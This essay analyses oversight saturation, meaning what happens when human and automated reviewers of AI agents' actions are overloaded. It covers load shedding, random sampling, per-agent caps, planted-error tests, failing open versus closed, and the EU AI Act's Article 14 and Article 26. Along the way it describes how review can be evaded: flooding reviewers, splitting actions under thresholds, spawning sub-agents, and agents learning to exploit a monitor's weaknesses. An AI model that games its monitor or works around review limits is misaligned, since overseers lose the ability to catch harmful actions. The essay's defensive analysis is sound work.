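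Companies that run large online services plan what to drop during overload. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google's engineers, describes giving every request one of four levels of importance. An overloaded server rejects requests at one level only if it is already rejecting everything at the levels below. Google also limits retries to about 10% of each client's requests, so they can't add much more than 10% to the load. By Huang and colleagues' condition for metastable failures, a service with this limit could safely run at about 91% of capacity, compared with a third if every client may resend each request twice.

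In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Amazon engineer David Yanacek recommends rejecting excess requests early so that the server can answer the rest before clients give up. He also advises against working on requests whose time limit has passed. Servers should prioritize the health checks that decide whether they stay in service, because losing a working server makes the overload worse.

Reviewers can follow the same advice by taking the riskiest items first and skipping any that have expired. Suppose 1,000 actions arrive each day and reviewers can check 160. If they choose at random, they see 16% of the harmful actions, compared with 70% if a risk score places that share among the top 160. The gain depends entirely on how well the score ranks harmful actions, which is one reason Bastani and Cachon favour AI systems that are predictably weak at certain tasks over systems that fail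 unpredictably.

The comparison with online services has a limit. A client gets an error when Google rejects its request and can try again later, but if a review desk skips an action that then runs anyway, nobody may learn that it was harmful.

People who know the priority rule can also work out which items won't be reviewed. If reviewers examine only purchases above €50,000, a dishonest supplier can avoid review by splitting a €60,000 order in two. The usual remedy is to check some of the remaining items at random. In the example, reviewers could check the 144 riskiest actions and a random 16 of the other 856, each of which would have a 1.9% chance of review. If someone hid 100 harmful actions among the 856, reviewers would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one, but someone who needed only one harmful action to succeed would still go unseen 98% of the time.

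Random checks also let reviewers estimate how many of the actions the priority rule leaves out are harmful. If they read 320 of these actions over a month and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the unread actions are harmful. That could still mean eight harmful actions a day. EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate for auditing decision logs. Here that would mean 100 checks a day, well over half of what the reviewers can do.

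### Limiting the inflow

A company that controls its agents can slow them down when checks fall behind. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow the agents, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers.

One way to make oversight degrade gradually is to limit how many unreviewed actions each agent can have. Suppose 30 agents may each have one action awaiting review and must stop until a reviewer decides on it. The queue can never exceed 30 actions, so at 20 checks an hour no agent waits more than about 90 minutes, even if the agents become much faster. Senders on the Internet limit their unacknowledged data in a similar way. Protection stays complete, but overload slows the work. Anthropic accepted a larger slowdown when it froze its training environments for a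 month.

The limit fails if agents can start new agents with their own allowances. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of sub-agents, though for a different problem, sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

Limits are harder to set for an organisation that doesn't control its sources. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions, but by November 2026 the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

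The cap limits how many papers each author can submit, so the total can still grow when more people submit. At five papers each, 333 people working alone could have filled the entire list. The increase doesn't prove that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them, but it shows that a limit on each source doesn't cap reviewers' total load.

The video may discourage careless submissions more than the per-author cap does, because it requires effort for every paper, including an author's first. It also adds to reviewers' work, because they have to watch it. A cap on total submissions would certainly limit their workload, but the committee would need a fair way to reject papers without reading them.

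### Asking less often

In Turan's simulation, sending every action to a tiring reviewer let more of the dangerous ones through, which suggests that escalation should depend on the reviewer's remaining capacity. A system could track how many careful checks a reviewer has left in the hour and raise the risk threshold for escalation as that number falls.

Gradual degradation needs a lower limit, or a heavy workload could lead the system to approve anything. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, but keep human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that affect outsiders, or that the system is unsure about.

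A rule against automatically approving irreversible actions sets a maximum load for each reviewer. Suppose a reviewer can check 20 actions an hour and 10% of the agents' actions are irreversible. At 60 actions an hour, the reviewer can check all six irreversible ones and 14 others. At 200 an hour, the irreversible actions take up all the reviewer's time. Above that, some irreversible actions have to wait, and the only safe response is to slow the agents.

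The rule works only if the system can recognise an irreversible action. Deleting a file may be reversible if a backup exists, while sending an email usually isn't. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that undoing an agent's actions requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist. Engineers can sometimes create one, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a temporary folder. The delay lets a reviewer catch up after a short burst of actions, but it gives no protection if nobody checks them before it ends.

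An attacker can also exploit a threshold that changes with load. An action that normally needs approval might run unreviewed when the reviewer is busy, so an attacker could use up the reviewer's time with harmless requests first. Requiring human review of irreversible actions even when reviewers are busy limits what the attacker gains.

The evidence for asking people for approval less frequently comes mainly from models. In Yan's experiment with standing rules, people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they saw, so a lighter load alone may not make them more careful.

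### More automated checking

Automated checks usually cost less than reviewers, and in Anthropic's test a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But a monitor with wider coverage raises more flags, so the staff who judge them can become the bottleneck.

A second monitor can filter those flags or look for harmful actions that the first one missed. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. If the second monitor also misses half of what the first one misses, the pair misses 5%.

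Shared errors are likely when both monitors use similar models, or when a monitor uses the same model as the agent it oversees. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates or be too agreeable towards it. Training can make this worse, because an agent that is rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping monitors' scores out of the agents' rewards. These errors would occur even when monitors have little to review, so extra capacity doesn't fix them.

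Automation can also help reviewers directly. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise agents' records, which could let a reviewer handle more cases in the same time. A summary might leave out the one suspicious line, though, so the reviewer still needs access to the original record. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, which helps to preserve their skills but takes time away from reviewing. Their list of controls for oversight saturation includes no measured effects, so it is little help in deciding whether to add these tools or another reviewer.

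### Measuring saturation before it does harm

Organisations can look for signs of saturation before an incident occurs. The measures in the table come from a longer list by Reid and colleagues, and each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Sign of saturation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of items in the queue | Approaches the deadline for decisions | Stays low if reviewers rush |
| Time spent on each item | Falls as load rises | Also falls when cases get easier or reviewers get better |
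| Share of AI decisions that reviewers override | Falls as load rises | Also falls when the AI improves |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Falls as load rises | Stays high if reviewers recognise the tests |

Planted errors give the most direct evidence. Reid and colleagues also suggest judging past cases with ample time and resources, then comparing the results with what overseers catch under their normal load. This turns the quiet-day test into an experiment. Using the same reviewers in both conditions, with different cases of equal difficulty, would help separate the effect of load from differences in expertise.

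A test with few planted errors can reliably detect only a large decline in reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers catch 36 of 40 planted errors in a quiet week and 24 of 40 in a busy one, their measured rate falls from 90% to 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 12 to 48 percentage points. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 planted errors in each period. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take ten hours per period.

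Planting errors can also motivate reviewers. In the earlier pay example, adding one planted error per 100 items would cut the loss needed to make checking worthwhile from $1,000 to about $10.

Official advice differs on whether to run such tests during real work. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because an error planted in a live system could cause a real error. The EDPS recommends planting errors regularly when this won't affect operators' performance or harm anyone. Reid and colleagues would put them among ordinary approvals.

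Live tests are safer if the system discards the planted item whatever the reviewer decides. A separate test environment avoids the danger altogether, but reviewers there know they are being tested and have no real queue to clear, so they will probably do better than they do at work.

A surge drill tests how the whole system performs under overload. Operators could raise the load to 100%, 110% and 125% of capacity, plant the same number of harmful items at each level, and record the share stopped in time. If that share falls from 90% to 82% and then 72%, protection is declining gradually. If it drops from 90% to 20% at 110% of capacity, the system is failing abruptly.

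The operators should then return the load to normal and check that the backlog clears, because some failures continue after their cause is gone. They should also run the drill with simulated actions, since adding load to a live queue could cause the overload the drill is meant to prevent.

### Choosing between failing open and failing closed

Sooner or later a check will be unavailable or too slow. If people can undo the actions it would have examined, letting those actions run and reviewing them later may do little harm. If they can't, holding the actions is usually safer. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, that the check would have caught it, and that holding an action costs $5 in delay. Holding every action is then cheaper if the average harmful action would cause more than $50,000 of damage.

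This calculation leaves out how people react to a check that keeps stopping their work. Suppose overload makes a check unavailable 1% of the time. If it fails open, 1% of actions go unchecked. If it fails closed, no actions go unchecked until someone gets frustrated and switches it off. Leaving it off for four days a year would let more unchecked actions through than failing open all year.

The risk is realistic, since many Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks off. If an attacker can cause the overload, the 1% figure understates the danger of failing open, because the attacker can then choose which actions run unchecked.

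When oversight capacity is exceeded, a system can hold irreversible actions and let reversible ones run, provided it records them and someone reviews them soon afterwards. Most work then continues, so people have less reason to switch the check off. For emergencies, an override that covers one task and expires after an hour leaves a much smaller gap in oversight than a permanent one.

Failing closed is safe only if stopping is safe. A Waymo car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Gardhouse and colleagues write that an emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if its designers anticipated those events, which is difficult when agents work in unfamiliar situations. Designers therefore have to define a safe stopping point for each kind of task and check during drills that the system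 reaches it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include some used in education and the administration of justice. An agent isn't high-risk just because it acts autonomously, so many coding agents may fall outside this rule.

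Article 14 does not apply yet. A regulation delaying it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

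Article 14 requires that effective review be possible, but sets no general staffing level. The system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state. The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Even this rule doesn't limit how many matches each person reviews.

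Staffing is mainly the responsibility of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough colleagues to share the work, but the article doesn't specify this and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Interpretations differ on how much deployers must do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design for oversight and specify measures, but that deployers have no clear duty to carry those measures out. According to AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, deployers do have that duty. Article 26 gives some support to AESIA's interpretation, because it tells deployers to follow the provider's instructions and refers to their "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

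If AESIA is right, a provider could create a staffing requirement through its instructions. If the instructions allowed each person to review at most 20 decisions an hour, a deployer that assigned 60 would not be following them. But a provider has little commercial reason to add a limit that makes its product more expensive to use.

The word "effectively" supports a stricter reading, since a person with no time to examine decisions can hardly oversee them effectively. According to a Leiden University summary (2026), a book chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink organises Article 14's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding and working environment. Workload fits most naturally under working environment.

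How much this reading matters in practice will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A saturated review desk could pass a checklist that requires only a trained reviewer and a stop button, but it would be much more likely to fail if regulators tested it by planting errors during its busiest hour.

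AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many, but gives no staffing level. An organisation that followed this advice without hiring could overload its reviewers. The EDPS addresses overload more directly by recommending a workload limit, but its checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance.
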